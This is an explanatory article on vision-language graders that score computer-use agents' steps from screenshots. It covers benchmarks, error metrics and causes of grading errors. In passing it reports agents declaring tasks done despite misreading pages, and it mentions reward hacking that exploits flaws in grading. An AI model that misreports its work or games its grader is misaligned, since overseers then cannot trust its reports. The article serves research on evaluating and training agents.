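# Step-by-step grading of computer-use agents by graders that misread the screen

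## How does a model grade an agent's steps from screenshots?

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI model that does tasks in software through the graphical user interface. It looks at the screen and clicks, types or scrolls. It is usually built on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. *EVIDENT* (2026) describes the work as a loop. The agent receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of its earlier actions, and writes the next action. A surrounding program then carries out that action and takes a new screenshot. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, allows actions such as a click at a given pixel, a typed string, a key combination or a scroll. The agent can also wait, or declare the task finished or infeasible.

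A run, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a test set for models that grade computer-use agents, represents a run as the instruction followed by alternating screenshots and actions, ending with a screenshot. Each action includes the agent's written reasoning. A step is one action together with the screens before and after it. The reasoning and the listed actions form the text record, which a grader usually reads alongside the screenshots.

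Screenshots leave out much of the software's state. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), includes application memory, files, databases and network state among the things the agent may not be able to see. Hidden state is any fact about the software that no recorded screenshot shows.

Agents have become very good at using computers. In 2024, the best model Xie and colleagues tested on OSWorld completed 12% of the tasks, while people completed 72%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4%, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026). Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) write in *cua-speedrun* that agents have passed human performance on many standard benchmarks. But agents still misread the screen. In December 2026, the leading agents scored 98% on 52 office tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*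 (2026), and models lost points mostly by misreading the page. They usually reported the work as done anyway. Graders are also VLMs and can misread a page in the same way.

### Why models took over from scripts

The older way to decide whether a run succeeded is a rule-based check, a hand-written program that inspects the software's state after the agent has stopped. It might open the saved spreadsheet or check that a cookie was deleted. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions for their 369 tasks, and occasionally needed reverse-engineering tools, such as to decrypt account data in the Thunderbird mail program. That much work is manageable for a benchmark but becomes a heavy burden for training, which can require thousands of tasks.

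In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why rule-based checks do not scale. Many different results can satisfy one instruction, and a rule cannot list them all, especially for an open-ended instruction like "draw a picture". Each application needs its own parser, which may break with the next version. Stored answers also become outdated, as when a task asks for a company's CEO and the company appoints a new one. Wan and colleagues used a model judge to grade about 1,000 runs, and it disagreed with the rules on 71. People who re-examined those 71 without knowing which verdict came from the model sided with it more often than with the rules. This is decent evidence that rules make mistakes, though it covers only the disputed cases, and Wan and colleagues still used rule-based checks to measure how well their own trained agents performed.

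Rules are also little help in grading single steps. They typically check the end state, which, as Dong points out, hides how and why an agent failed. In programming, a compiler or a unit test can check intermediate work, but *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most clicks and menu selections have no comparable automatic signal. The next screenshot may show whether a click landed, but it may take several more steps to tell whether it was the right thing to click.

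Researchers have used vision-language models (VLMs) to grade agents from screenshots. A grader, also called a judge, critic, verifier or reward model, is any model that scores an agent's steps or runs. An outcome grader gives one score to the whole run, and a process reward model scores each step. Some graders do both.

A judge agent takes several actions before it gives a score. Wan and colleagues' system, for example, first turns the run into a text timeline that records what changed at each step and which element each click hit. A controlling model reads the timeline. Where it lacks evidence, it picks one screenshot and sends a question about it to a second model, which receives only that image and question. After at most eight rounds, the controlling model scores the run and classifies every step.

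Step grading began in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions, each positive, negative or neutral, and found that a grader trained on them picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final results. Later work looked for labels that took less human effort. *LeanPRM* (2026) cites Math-Shepherd, which rates a step by whether sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied VLM graders to tasks on websites and phones, mostly to grade whole runs. Two months later, *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used such a grader, also on whole runs, as the reward for training an Android agent. The agent reached a 67.2% success rate, compared with 17.7% from imitating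 human demonstrations. Process reward models for graphical interfaces followed in 2025. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained one for web pages that scores progress against a checklist of subgoals, and *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes another, GUI-Shepherd, trained on 52,000 interactions. The designs of 2026 differ largely in the evidence they use to grade a step: milestones distilled from successful runs, tracked items on the screen, or, in the design by Shang and colleagues, all the actions that served the same subgoal.

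### What makes a step correct

Lin and colleagues give a formal definition. Write *o*ᵢ for the screen before step *i*, *a*ᵢ for the action and *o*ᵢ₊₁ for the screen after it. The step is correct if

*p*(success | *o*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ) > *p*(success | *o*ᵢ),

that is, if the action raised the probability that the task ends in success. It is incorrect if the probability fell, so that the agent now has something to repair, and redundant if the probability stayed the same.

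Nobody observes these probabilities, so annotators judge them by eye. The true values depend on which agent continues from there, since a strong agent backs out of a wrong menu where a weak one gets lost. Under this definition, a step and its run can deserve opposite grades, so Lin and colleagues labeled bad actions inside successful runs and good actions inside failed ones.

Redundant steps are harder to grade than wrong ones. A wrong step usually has an effect that a later action must undo. To call a step redundant, the annotator has to decide that it did not change the chance of success at all, and an extra scroll may have been pointless or may have shown the agent that an option was missing. *StainFlow* (2026) notes that redundant actions also occur in successful runs, so the final result does not help identify them. Lin and colleagues found them considerably harder to identify reliably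 than incorrect actions, and much less harmful, and largely left them out. Other schemes add labels for steps that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The grader of Shang and colleagues chooses among six labels, including "exploratory" and "redundant", and Wan and colleagues use nine classes, of which only three count as errors.

### What the grader receives

A typical grader gets the instruction, some of the screenshots, the text record and written directions on how to judge, but the mix varies a lot. Pan and colleagues mostly supplied only the last screenshot and the list of actions, because they had seen no gain from including earlier screenshots. A template from the open-source project OpenCUA supplies the screenshots before and after the latest action, along with the agent's stated thought and the code that produced the click. For their tests, Lin and colleagues removed the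 thought from this template, added screenshots of earlier steps and marked where the click landed with a red circle. They also tested a template from the SEAgent project, which supplies screenshots from the whole run, and the grader has to work out the actions from those.

A grader that sees nothing after the current step can easily accept a plausible click that did damage later. Showing it the whole run provides the later evidence, but it then has to find the one screenshot that matters among many.

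### What the grades are for

The simplest use of a grader is to filter an agent's training data. Developers let the agent attempt many tasks, keep what the grader approves, and train the agent to imitate it. Pan and colleagues did this for an iPhone agent, using a grader that scored each step, and reported a relative improvement of around 75%.

Grades can also steer an agent while it works. In *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the agent proposes several candidate actions, a process reward model scores each, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. Kim and colleagues explain that this choice has to happen step by step because an agent cannot book a non-refundable plane ticket eight times and then keep the best attempt. The grader has to predict each action's effect, since there is no screenshot of the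 result yet.

The third use is reinforcement learning, the one in which grading errors can feed back into the agent's behavior. The agent attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts toward whatever scored well. The training method uses a number called the advantage to set how strongly to encourage or discourage an action. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as how much better an action is than the average in the same situation.

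GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), computes this number by comparing several of the agent's runs on the same task. It takes each run's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread of the scores. If four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the two successes get a positive advantage and the two failures an equally large negative one. If all four runs score the same, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

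When only the outcome is graded, every step gets the score of the whole run, so a pointless click in a successful run is reinforced as much as the click that accomplished the task. Step grades can separate the two if each step gets its own correction, as in the method of Shang and colleagues. But they also give the agent more scores to raise by reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading without doing the task better.

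### One wrong grade, four possible causes

The following case is invented. A user asks an agent to make sure that a laptop does not download updates automatically. The run has five steps:

1. The agent opens the settings window.
2. It clicks "System".
3. It clicks "Updates". A page appears with a small switch, "Download automatically", which is already off.
4. It clicks the switch, which turns on, and writes that automatic downloads are now off.
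5. It closes the window and declares the task done.

Step 4 is incorrect under the formal definition because the laptop was already in the right state, and someone now has to undo the click. The screenshot after step 4 shows the switch on, but the grader reads it as off and accepts the step. This is a misreading, an error about something the screenshot shows.

In slightly different versions of this example, the grader gives the same wrong grade for other reasons. One is hidden state. If the switch starts on and the agent turns it off, but the program fails to save the change, the grader can read every pixel correctly and still accept a step that achieved nothing. Another is missing software knowledge. If the agent instead turns off a neighboring switch, "Install automatically", a grader that reads the label correctly but lacks the knowledge that downloads continue regardless will also accept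 the step. The third is faulty reasoning. In the original run, the grader could correctly note that the switch is on and that the user wanted it off, then conclude that the step succeeded because the agent clicked the relevant control.

A sharper image or a model with better vision would help with misreading, but not with missing information, missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Lin and colleagues found real examples of all four, though in grades of whole runs rather than single steps. In one run, the grader did not notice that the last few characters of a line lacked strike-through formatting. In another, the task required an image under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size. In a third, the agent magnified the entire screen when the user had asked for larger text, and the grader did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for the two. In a fourth, the grader recognized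 that a decimal-separator setting was correct, then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion.

### Counting the errors

A false success is a failed run or wrong step that the grader accepts. A false failure is a successful run or correct step that the grader rejects. A grader has a leniency bias if it makes many more false successes than false failures.

Overall accuracy can hide such a bias, because most steps in most runs are correct. Suppose, in another invented case, that 90 of 100 steps are correct, and the grader accepts 88 of those and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy is 92%, even though it misses more than half of the errors.

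| Measure | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all grades that are right | 92% |
| Success recall (recall) | share of true successes the grader accepts | 88 of 90, or 98% |
| Failure recall (specificity) | share of true failures the grader catches | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Precision | share of accepted steps that are correct | 88 of 94, or 94% |
| Negative predictive value | share of rejected steps that are wrong | 4 of 6, or 67% |

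The grader is right 92% of the time and misses most of the mistakes. One that accepted everything would score 90%.

The imbalance is realistic, since only about 500 of the roughly 5,000 labels in Wan and colleagues' step-labeled test set mark errors. They therefore report F1 over the error steps. F1 combines precision and recall into a single figure that is low whenever either is low. Because the error steps are the positive class here, "recall" means failure recall, and "precision" means what Lin and colleagues call negative predictive value. In the invented case, the F1 over error steps is 50%.

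The most important measure depends on how the grades are used. Filtering for imitation can still work with low success recall, since developers can collect more runs, but every false success goes into the training data. Reinforcement learning also trains the agent on rejected steps, so false failures do harm there too. Lin and colleagues therefore prioritize precision and negative predictive value over the two recalls.

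## How often are step grades wrong?

The better graders are wrong on about one in five to one in three of the hardest steps. When they grade every step of a run, they miss more than half of the mistakes. Both findings come from deliberately difficult test sets, so graders may do better in everyday use, though these tests cannot show by how much. Verdicts on whole runs are more accurate, but they are little help in judging single steps, because successful and failed runs can both contain a mix of good and bad steps.

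### The steps most likely to fool a grader

*CUARewardBench* (October 2025) contains 346 labeled steps from runs in which seven agents attempted OSWorld tasks. Lin and colleagues selected 182 good actions that greatly improved the chance of success without being the obvious choice, and 164 bad actions that did serious damage while seeming reasonable. Routine steps, such as opening the right program, are mostly absent. Graders are therefore probably more accurate on a typical step than on this set, but the outcome of a run depends heavily on steps like these.

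The original tests covered seven open models. GLM-4.5V was the most accurate at grading steps, with 67.9% correct. It accepted 162 of the 182 good actions but rejected only 73 of the 164 bad ones. A grader that accepted every action would score 52.6%, slightly more than the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored with the same prompt.

Newer models do better on the same 346 steps, according to results Shang and colleagues published in October 2026. In the table, "up to the step" means the OpenCUA template, which leaves out everything after the graded step, and "whole run" means the SEAgent template, which includes it.

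| Grader | Evidence supplied | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | none needed | 100% | 0% | 52.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | up to the step | 89.0% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | whole run | 66.1% | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | up to the step | 95.1% | 36.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | whole run | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5 | up to the step | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
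| GPT-5 | whole run | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, method of Shang and colleagues | steps grouped by subgoal | 88.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 grades more strictly with the second template than with the first, accepting 14% of the wrong steps instead of 38%, but rejecting 35% of the correct ones instead of 8%. Its accuracy differs by less than three points between the two. Lin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in several older models. Besides supplying the later screenshots, the SEAgent template includes instructions to look for redundant steps, the first error and better alternatives, which give the grader more grounds for rejecting a step.

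Shang and colleagues' subgoal method gave the best result. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's score by about 14 points over the OpenCUA template without changing the model. The grader still accepted 44 of the 164 wrong steps and rejected 21 of the 182 correct ones.

### Every step of a run

A grader used in training has to find a few mistakes among many correct steps. Wan and colleagues' test set, CUAStepBench, is closer to that situation. It includes labels for all 5,634 executed steps in 278 runs, which cover 177 applications on Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and the web. The average run has about 20 steps, and roughly two are wrong.

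SeekJudge-9B, the small model that Wan and colleagues trained to run their judge agent, reached 44.5% precision and 33.1% recall on the wrong steps. Taking the number of wrong steps as 500, it caught about 165 and missed 335. It also flagged about 206 correct steps, so more than half of its objections were mistaken. The same arithmetic gives approximate counts for the other graders:

| Grader | Wrong steps caught | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps flagged | F1 over wrong steps |
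|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 215 | 285 | 226 | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 165 | 335 | 206 | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 153 | 347 | 156 | 37.9% |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 63 | 437 | 31 | 21.2% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 71 | 429 | 347 | 15.5% |
| Flags every step | 500 | 0 | 5,134 | 16.3% |

Even the strongest pair of models, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in control and Gemini 3.0 Flash inspecting the screenshots, missed 57% of the mistakes. The comparison puts CUAJudge and OS-Themis at somewhat of a disadvantage, because these rival systems do not normally grade steps. Wan and colleagues gave them SeekJudge's step prompt for this test.

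Accuracy alone doesn't show these misses, as in the earlier invented example. SeekJudge-9B is about 90% accurate, yet it gives about 541 wrong grades, more than the 500 a grader would give by accepting every step. CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B gives the fewest wrong grades, about 468, but misses seven out of eight of the agents' mistakes.

These runs are harder than average. Wan and colleagues ran their own grader, using larger models, over the candidate runs and kept those it could not confidently call a success or a failure. They later removed runs whose cause of error repeated one already in the set. This selection probably lowers the scores, but the effect is hard to estimate because the filter also removed runs the grader had confidently misjudged and selected for uncertainty about a run's outcome rather than its steps.

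### Judging whether a step helped

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang et al., September 2026) reports 67,264 human labels on the steps of 305 long tasks. For each step, the grader has to identify the agent's subgoal and decide whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts as much as the common one.

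| Judgment about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal it targets | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9% | 91.6% |
| Whether it makes progress | 74.7% | 94.1% |
| Whether it completes the subgoal | 94.3% | 97.6% |

Progress is the closest of the four to step correctness, and the grader scores about 19 points lower than people on it. The gap may be larger in practice, because Wang and colleagues scored progress only on steps where the grader had got the subgoal and its feasibility right. So a strong model can identify what an agent is trying to do and when it has finished, but often misjudge whether the steps in between helped.

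Some of these judgments are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues give the example of an edit that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, which could reasonably be graded as progress or not. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the gap, because people judged the same cases. The grader judged subgoals feasible too often, and more reasoning made this worse. People marked subgoals as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning.

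Cheaper graders did much worse on progress. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, scored 52.8% at about a sixteenth of the cost. This tradeoff matters for training, where a developer may need to grade a very large number of steps.

Another way to test a grader is to tell it that a run failed and ask for the earliest step that introduced the error behind the failure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CUADebug* with 204 failed OSWorld runs, a test set they called CUAErrorBench. The graders named exactly the right step in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model, the method and the source of the runs. On the largest group, 144 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, they named the right step in 21% to 29% of cases and came within two steps of it in 35% to 48%. Picking one step out of as many as 50 is a stricter test than accepting or rejecting each step, so these percentages are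 not comparable with the accuracies above. They do suggest that knowing a run failed gives a grader only limited help in finding the step that caused the failure.

### Grading an action before it happens

Graders that steer an agent have to judge each action before the agent takes it. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces OS-Critic Bench to measure how well they do this. The model Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed actions for existing screenshots, and human experts judged whether each one would advance the task. Of the 738 proposals, 438 are for phones, 152 for desktops and 148 for websites. Half are right and half are wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

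GPT-5 scored 68.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.6%. OS-Oracle-7B, a small grader that Wu and colleagues trained, scored 68.0%. GPT-5 did better on desktops (73.7%) than on websites (59.5%). Some of the graders' errors were wrong predictions about what a click would do, so these scores don't show how often graders misjudge steps already taken.

Graders at this level of accuracy can raise or lower an agent's success rate. The supplement to *OS-Oracle* describes a test in which a grader could reject an agent's proposed action and make the agent try again, up to three times. The agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded on 29.2% of OSWorld tasks without a grader, 31.0% with OS-Oracle-7B, and 24.2% with GUI-Critic-R1, which had scored 59.5% on OS-Critic Bench. OS-Oracle-7B helped another agent, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, more, raising its success rate from 5.0% to 11.6%. Wu and colleagues think UI-TARS gained less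 because it is poor at following feedback.

### Whole runs are easier, up to a point

In *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V graded whole runs with up to 82.0% accuracy, 14 points higher than its best result on steps. The two figures are not quite comparable because of how Lin and colleagues chose the steps, but strong models also grade whole runs well in a much larger test.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 runs on the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu, and tested 27 models as graders. People judged 440 of the runs successful and 579 failed. Each model received the last five screenshots and the full text record and gave a single verdict on the run, so the results don't measure accuracy on individual steps. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, and the weakest model reached 69.4%.

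Accuracy dropped sharply on a subset of 284 hard runs. Sun and colleagues mostly chose runs on which their human annotators had at first disagreed, and deliberately included more failures, so about 70% of the runs were failures. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%, and the average grader's fell to 52%. A grader that rejected every run would also have scored about 70%.

Balanced accuracy, the average of success recall and failure recall, removes this distortion. The grader that always rejects has a failure recall of 100% and a success recall of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 has about 70% on both recalls, and its balanced accuracy stays at 69.7%, which is mediocre for these runs but clearly better than always rejecting.

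The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the hard runs, GPT-5.2 has a plain accuracy of 63.0%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 59.2%, but it reaches that score by rejecting most runs, including 70% of the successful ones. On balanced accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher, with 68.1% to GPT-5.2's 53.8%.

### Most graders are too lenient

Sun and colleagues found three times as many false successes as false failures across all the graders, and about twice as many among the strongest graders. Averaging the recalls they list for the 27 models, graders accepted about 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. The imbalance is therefore not explained by the full set containing more failed runs than successful ones.

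The bias varies a lot between graders. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly balanced, accepting 11% of failed runs and rejecting 9% of successful ones. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted more than half of the failed runs, and almost all of those in the hard subset. GPT-5.2 was too strict. Still, the most common mistake for each of the 27 models was accepting a task that the agent had left incomplete. Sun and colleagues connect this to how much weight graders give the agent's own account of its work.

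The three-to-one ratio applies to runs and may not hold for steps. Step graders are often lenient too. On CUAStepBench, SeekJudge-9B accepted 67% of the wrong steps and rejected about 4% of the correct ones. In *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V with the OpenCUA template made 91 false successes and 20 false failures. But GPT-5 became too strict when the template changed, so leniency toward steps depends on the instructions and the evidence as well as the model.

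### How firm are the human labels?

If 5% of the labels used to check a grader are wrong, a perfect grader will appear to be wrong 5% of the time.

The best evidence on step labels comes from Wang and colleagues, whose annotators and reviewers labeled the same steps independently before comparing their labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. Kappa was 0.987 for the subgoal, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. Progress and feasibility are therefore the hardest judgments for people, as they are for the models, but people still agree on them most of the time.

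In CUAErrorBench, two annotators named the same root-cause step in 85.8% of cases before any discussion, and disagreed on about 29 of the 204 runs. That is high agreement given how many steps they could choose from, but it may be somewhat inflated. Zhang and colleagues had the annotators verify diagnoses that a model had proposed, and people who start from the same diagnosis tend to agree more.

CUAStepBench is weaker on this point. Wan and colleagues had one annotator check every label twice, then used GPT-5.5, running in the coding agent Codex, to flag suspicious ones. Two annotators reviewed the 51 flagged cases, corrected 12 and discarded 7. An independent expert later judged all 278 runs from the same evidence a grader receives and agreed with the final labels on 80.9% of them (F1 82.2%), disagreeing on about 53. Wan and colleagues reasonably regard the final labels as more reliable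 than a single reading, but this much disagreement shows how hard the runs are to judge from screenshots.

The expert's score applies to verdicts on runs. Wan and colleagues give no human score for steps, so it is unclear how many of the 500 wrong steps a careful person would have found. If the annotator had wrongly marked just 2% of the correct steps as mistakes, about 100 of the 500 steps labeled wrong would be correct, and some of the grader's apparent misses would be correct grades.

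The labels in *OSReward* had more independent checking. Three people judged every run separately and all agreed on 75% of them, and two senior reviewers discussed each remaining run. Reviewers later rechecked 373 candidates for the hard subset and corrected 18 labels, about 5%.

### The strongest models are missing

None of these tests includes the strongest models of December 2026. The most capable step grader tested was GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues could not compare it with models from other companies because Claude, Gemini and the open models returned errors when asked to grade a long run in one request, which can mean sending hundreds of screenshots. On CUAStepBench, GPT-5.5 in Codex was the most accurate automated grader of whole runs, with an F1 of 77.9%, but Wan and colleagues report no step grades for it.

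Newer models would probably score higher. The best accuracy on the 346 steps of *CUARewardBench* rose from about 68% to 81% within a year, partly because of better models and partly because of better ways of arranging the evidence. It is less clear how much this progress helps a grader find two wrong steps in a run of 20, where even a low false-alarm rate can lead it to flag more correct steps than wrong ones.

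## Which grading errors come from misreading the screen?

Misreading the screen caused about 30% of a grader's wrong verdicts in the most direct count available. The share rises to nearly half if misreading includes wrong guesses about what the agent clicked. The count covers only 53 verdicts, all on whole runs and by one model from 2025. No comparable breakdown seems to exist for step grades, so any estimate for those rests on indirect evidence.

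As in the earlier example of the laptop's update switch, different causes can lead to the same wrong grade. The grader's written explanation sometimes shows which cause was responsible. Researchers can also change what the grader receives and see whether its grades change.

### Sorting 53 wrong verdicts by cause

Lin and colleagues examined errors that GLM-4.5V, their most accurate grader, made on the runs in *CUARewardBench*. They used the SEAgent template, which supplies screenshots but no list of actions, and gave each error one cause:

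| Cause | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 35.8% | recognized that a decimal-separator setting was correct, then concluded the opposite |
| Visual understanding | 16 | 30.2% | missed that the last few characters of a line had no strike-through |
| Action understanding | 9 | 17.0% | concluded that the agent had not confirmed a dialog box, although it had clicked "OK" |
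| Missing knowledge | 8 | 15.1% | did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for larger text and a magnified screen |
| Hidden state | 1 | 1.9% | had no screenshot that showed the size of a compressed image |

The strike-through error is clearly a misreading. The compressed-image error clearly comes from hidden state, because the agent had made the file small enough but no screenshot could show this.

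The "OK" click is only partly a misreading. The grader misjudged what had happened between two neighboring screenshots, but it only had to guess because the template left out the list of actions. Lin and colleagues report that marking the position of each click on the screenshot, as the OpenCUA template does, greatly reduces such errors. Misreading accounts for 25 of the 53 errors (47%) if these nine cases are included, and 16 of the remaining 44 (36%) if they are not.

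These shares are imprecise. Even if the 53 errors were a random sample of all the errors this grader would make, the true share of visual errors could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 43%. Reasoning errors outnumber visual ones by only three cases, too few to tell which type is more common.

The mix of causes may also differ for other graders. GLM-4.5V was rather strict with this template. Judging by its recalls, it rejected about 32 successful runs and accepted about 22 failed ones, whereas most graders err toward accepting failures. A more lenient grader might make fewer errors like the "OK" click, where GLM-4.5V rejected a success, and more like the strike-through, where it accepted a failure.

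Lin and colleagues conclude that "visual reasoning" is the most important ability for a grader, but their comparison of models is stronger evidence for the importance of reasoning than of vision. GUI-OWL-32B is Qwen2.5-VL-32B with further training on computer use, so it has seen many more software screens. Yet it graded whole runs about two points less accurately than the original, and steps up to 4.5 points less accurately. It also wrote much shorter explanations, and Lin and colleagues think it lost some of its ability to reason. The same kind of training improved the smaller GUI-OWL-7B, perhaps because the original 7B model had little reasoning ability to lose. The differences at 32B are small, but they suggest that familiarity with screens is not enough to make a good grader.

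### Why one grader nearly matched people

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports much better results. Its benchmark has 181 Windows tasks, most of which involve several programs. Each feasible task has about five checkpoints on average, which are states that any successful run must pass through. For a task that asks the agent to tidy up a configuration file, the checkpoints are that the file is open in the editor, its content is correctly formatted, and the agent has saved it. A grader, Qwen3-VL-Plus, looks at the run and answers yes or no for each checkpoint.

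Two people graded 518 checkpoints from 100 tasks, and Li and colleagues compared their consensus with the grader's answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.91). If agents reached about half of the checkpoints, the grader agreed with people on roughly 93% of all 518 and disagreed on about 35. For the final state of each task, kappa was 0.83, but with only 100 cases the interval is wider, from 0.67 to 0.95.

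The disagreements came mainly from states that were covered or only briefly visible. The grader wrongly marked success when an action looked successful in the history but another window covered the actual result. It wrongly marked failure when the agent briefly reached the required state and then minimized or switched the window. Li and colleagues call this visual ambiguity, but better vision would help only when a screenshot captured the state and the grader overlooked it, not when the state was missing from every screenshot.

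This level of agreement seems hard to reconcile with the results on single steps, where even the best grader on CUAStepBench missed more than half of the mistakes. The main difference is probably what the grader is asked. With a checkpoint, the grader knows exactly what to look for, such as an open file or a sent email. To grade a step, it has to decide whether an action improved the chance of success, which no screenshot shows directly. Similarly, in OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at recognizing completed subgoals than at judging progress. It had the same screenshots for both judgments, so poor vision probably doesn't explain most of that difference.

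The cases in WindowsWorld were probably easier as well. Li and colleagues sampled tasks from each difficulty level, whereas both step benchmarks were deliberately built from hard cases. The agents in WindowsWorld also tended to get stuck early. The best reached about half the checkpoints, and several reached fewer than one in ten. If an agent never opened the mail program, a grader can easily tell that it did not send the email. Kappa does not correct for easy cases like this.

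Shang and colleagues' subgoal method made the same model a much better step grader just by rearranging the evidence. Many of the original errors must therefore have come from overlooking evidence or failing to connect it, which is another reason to doubt that misreading explains most step errors.

### Failures that only the screen reveals

Graders are worse at catching an agent's failure when the evidence is on the screen and not in the text record. Sun and colleagues had people tag each failed run with the kinds of mistakes the agent had made. Planning errors include breaking the task down badly or declaring success too early. Action errors occur when the agent has the right plan and the right target but clicks the wrong spot or presses the wrong keys. Perception errors occur when it misreads text, misses an error message or responds to a button that does not exist. Another category covers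 forgetting earlier information.

On the hard subset, OSReward-Hard, graders had the most trouble with failures involving perception errors, followed by those involving action errors. They caught planning failures much more often. Sun and colleagues explain that planning failures are visible in the agent's written thoughts and actions, so a grader can spot them by reading the text.

A perception error is harder to spot this way because the agent's account contains the same error. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an agent had to look up Nvidia's beta, a measure of how strongly a share price moves with the market. It reached the right page on Yahoo Finance but misread both the value and the period it covered. The agent's reasoning can look sensible in such a case, so the grader has to read the same small figures correctly to catch the mistake.

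The tags describe the agents' mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence of the graders' mistakes. A grader that missed the wrong beta may have misread the page or not checked it at all. The comparison is also somewhat unclear because a run can have several tags, and 86% of the failed runs in the full benchmark involved a planning error.

In some cases, the grader may not have had the evidence. Sun and colleagues gave the graders only the last five screenshots, which can leave out an early mistake. They had eight graders judge OSWorld runs and compared the verdicts with rule-based checks. On runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that the graders accepted rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to the missing screenshots, but long tasks are also harder to judge in other ways, so the screenshots may explain only part of the decline.

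Platform differences are similarly hard to interpret. Windows runs were the hardest to grade and phone runs the easiest, which could be due to screen resolution or run length. Sun and colleagues recorded Windows at high resolutions (2K and 4K), so graders may have missed small details. Windows runs could also last up to 100 steps, while phone runs typically had around a dozen.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

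Before a grader can read a detail, it has to find the screenshot that shows it. Wan and colleagues call these two tasks localization and extraction. In a 20-step run, localization might mean finding the one screenshot that shows a saved setting, and extraction would mean reading whether the setting is on or off. A grader can fail at localization even if its vision is excellent.

Wan and colleagues tested how extra images affect a grader that already has the decisive screenshot. They used GPT-5.5 in Codex to select 123 CUAStepBench runs whose outcome a single screenshot could settle. The grader was CUAJudge with the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes in all the images at once and gives a verdict on the whole run. In one version of the test, they added other screenshots from the same run. In the other, they added images of meaningless noise that took up the same number of tokens, the units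 in which a model processes its input.

As the number of real screenshots grew, F1 fell from 68% to 61%. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the grader accepted more runs, and a larger share of those were failures. With noise images instead, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose, possibly because the extra tokens gave the model more room for computation. The drop therefore came from what the real screenshots showed, not from the length of the input.

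Wan and colleagues interpret the drop as a decline in reading, since the decisive screenshot was always present. But the grader still had to identify it, and each extra real screenshot added another candidate, whereas noise is easy to rule out. The extra screenshots may also have misled the grader by showing an earlier state of the same setting, or plausible work that made the run look successful. The shift toward acceptance fits this last explanation. Labeling the decisive screenshot would show how much of the drop comes from the search, and adding screenshots from unrelated runs would show whether plausible work contributes to it.

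Even before the padding built up, 44% of the runs this grader accepted were failures. It had few images to search at that point, so most of those errors must have come from something other than trouble finding the evidence, such as misreading, missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

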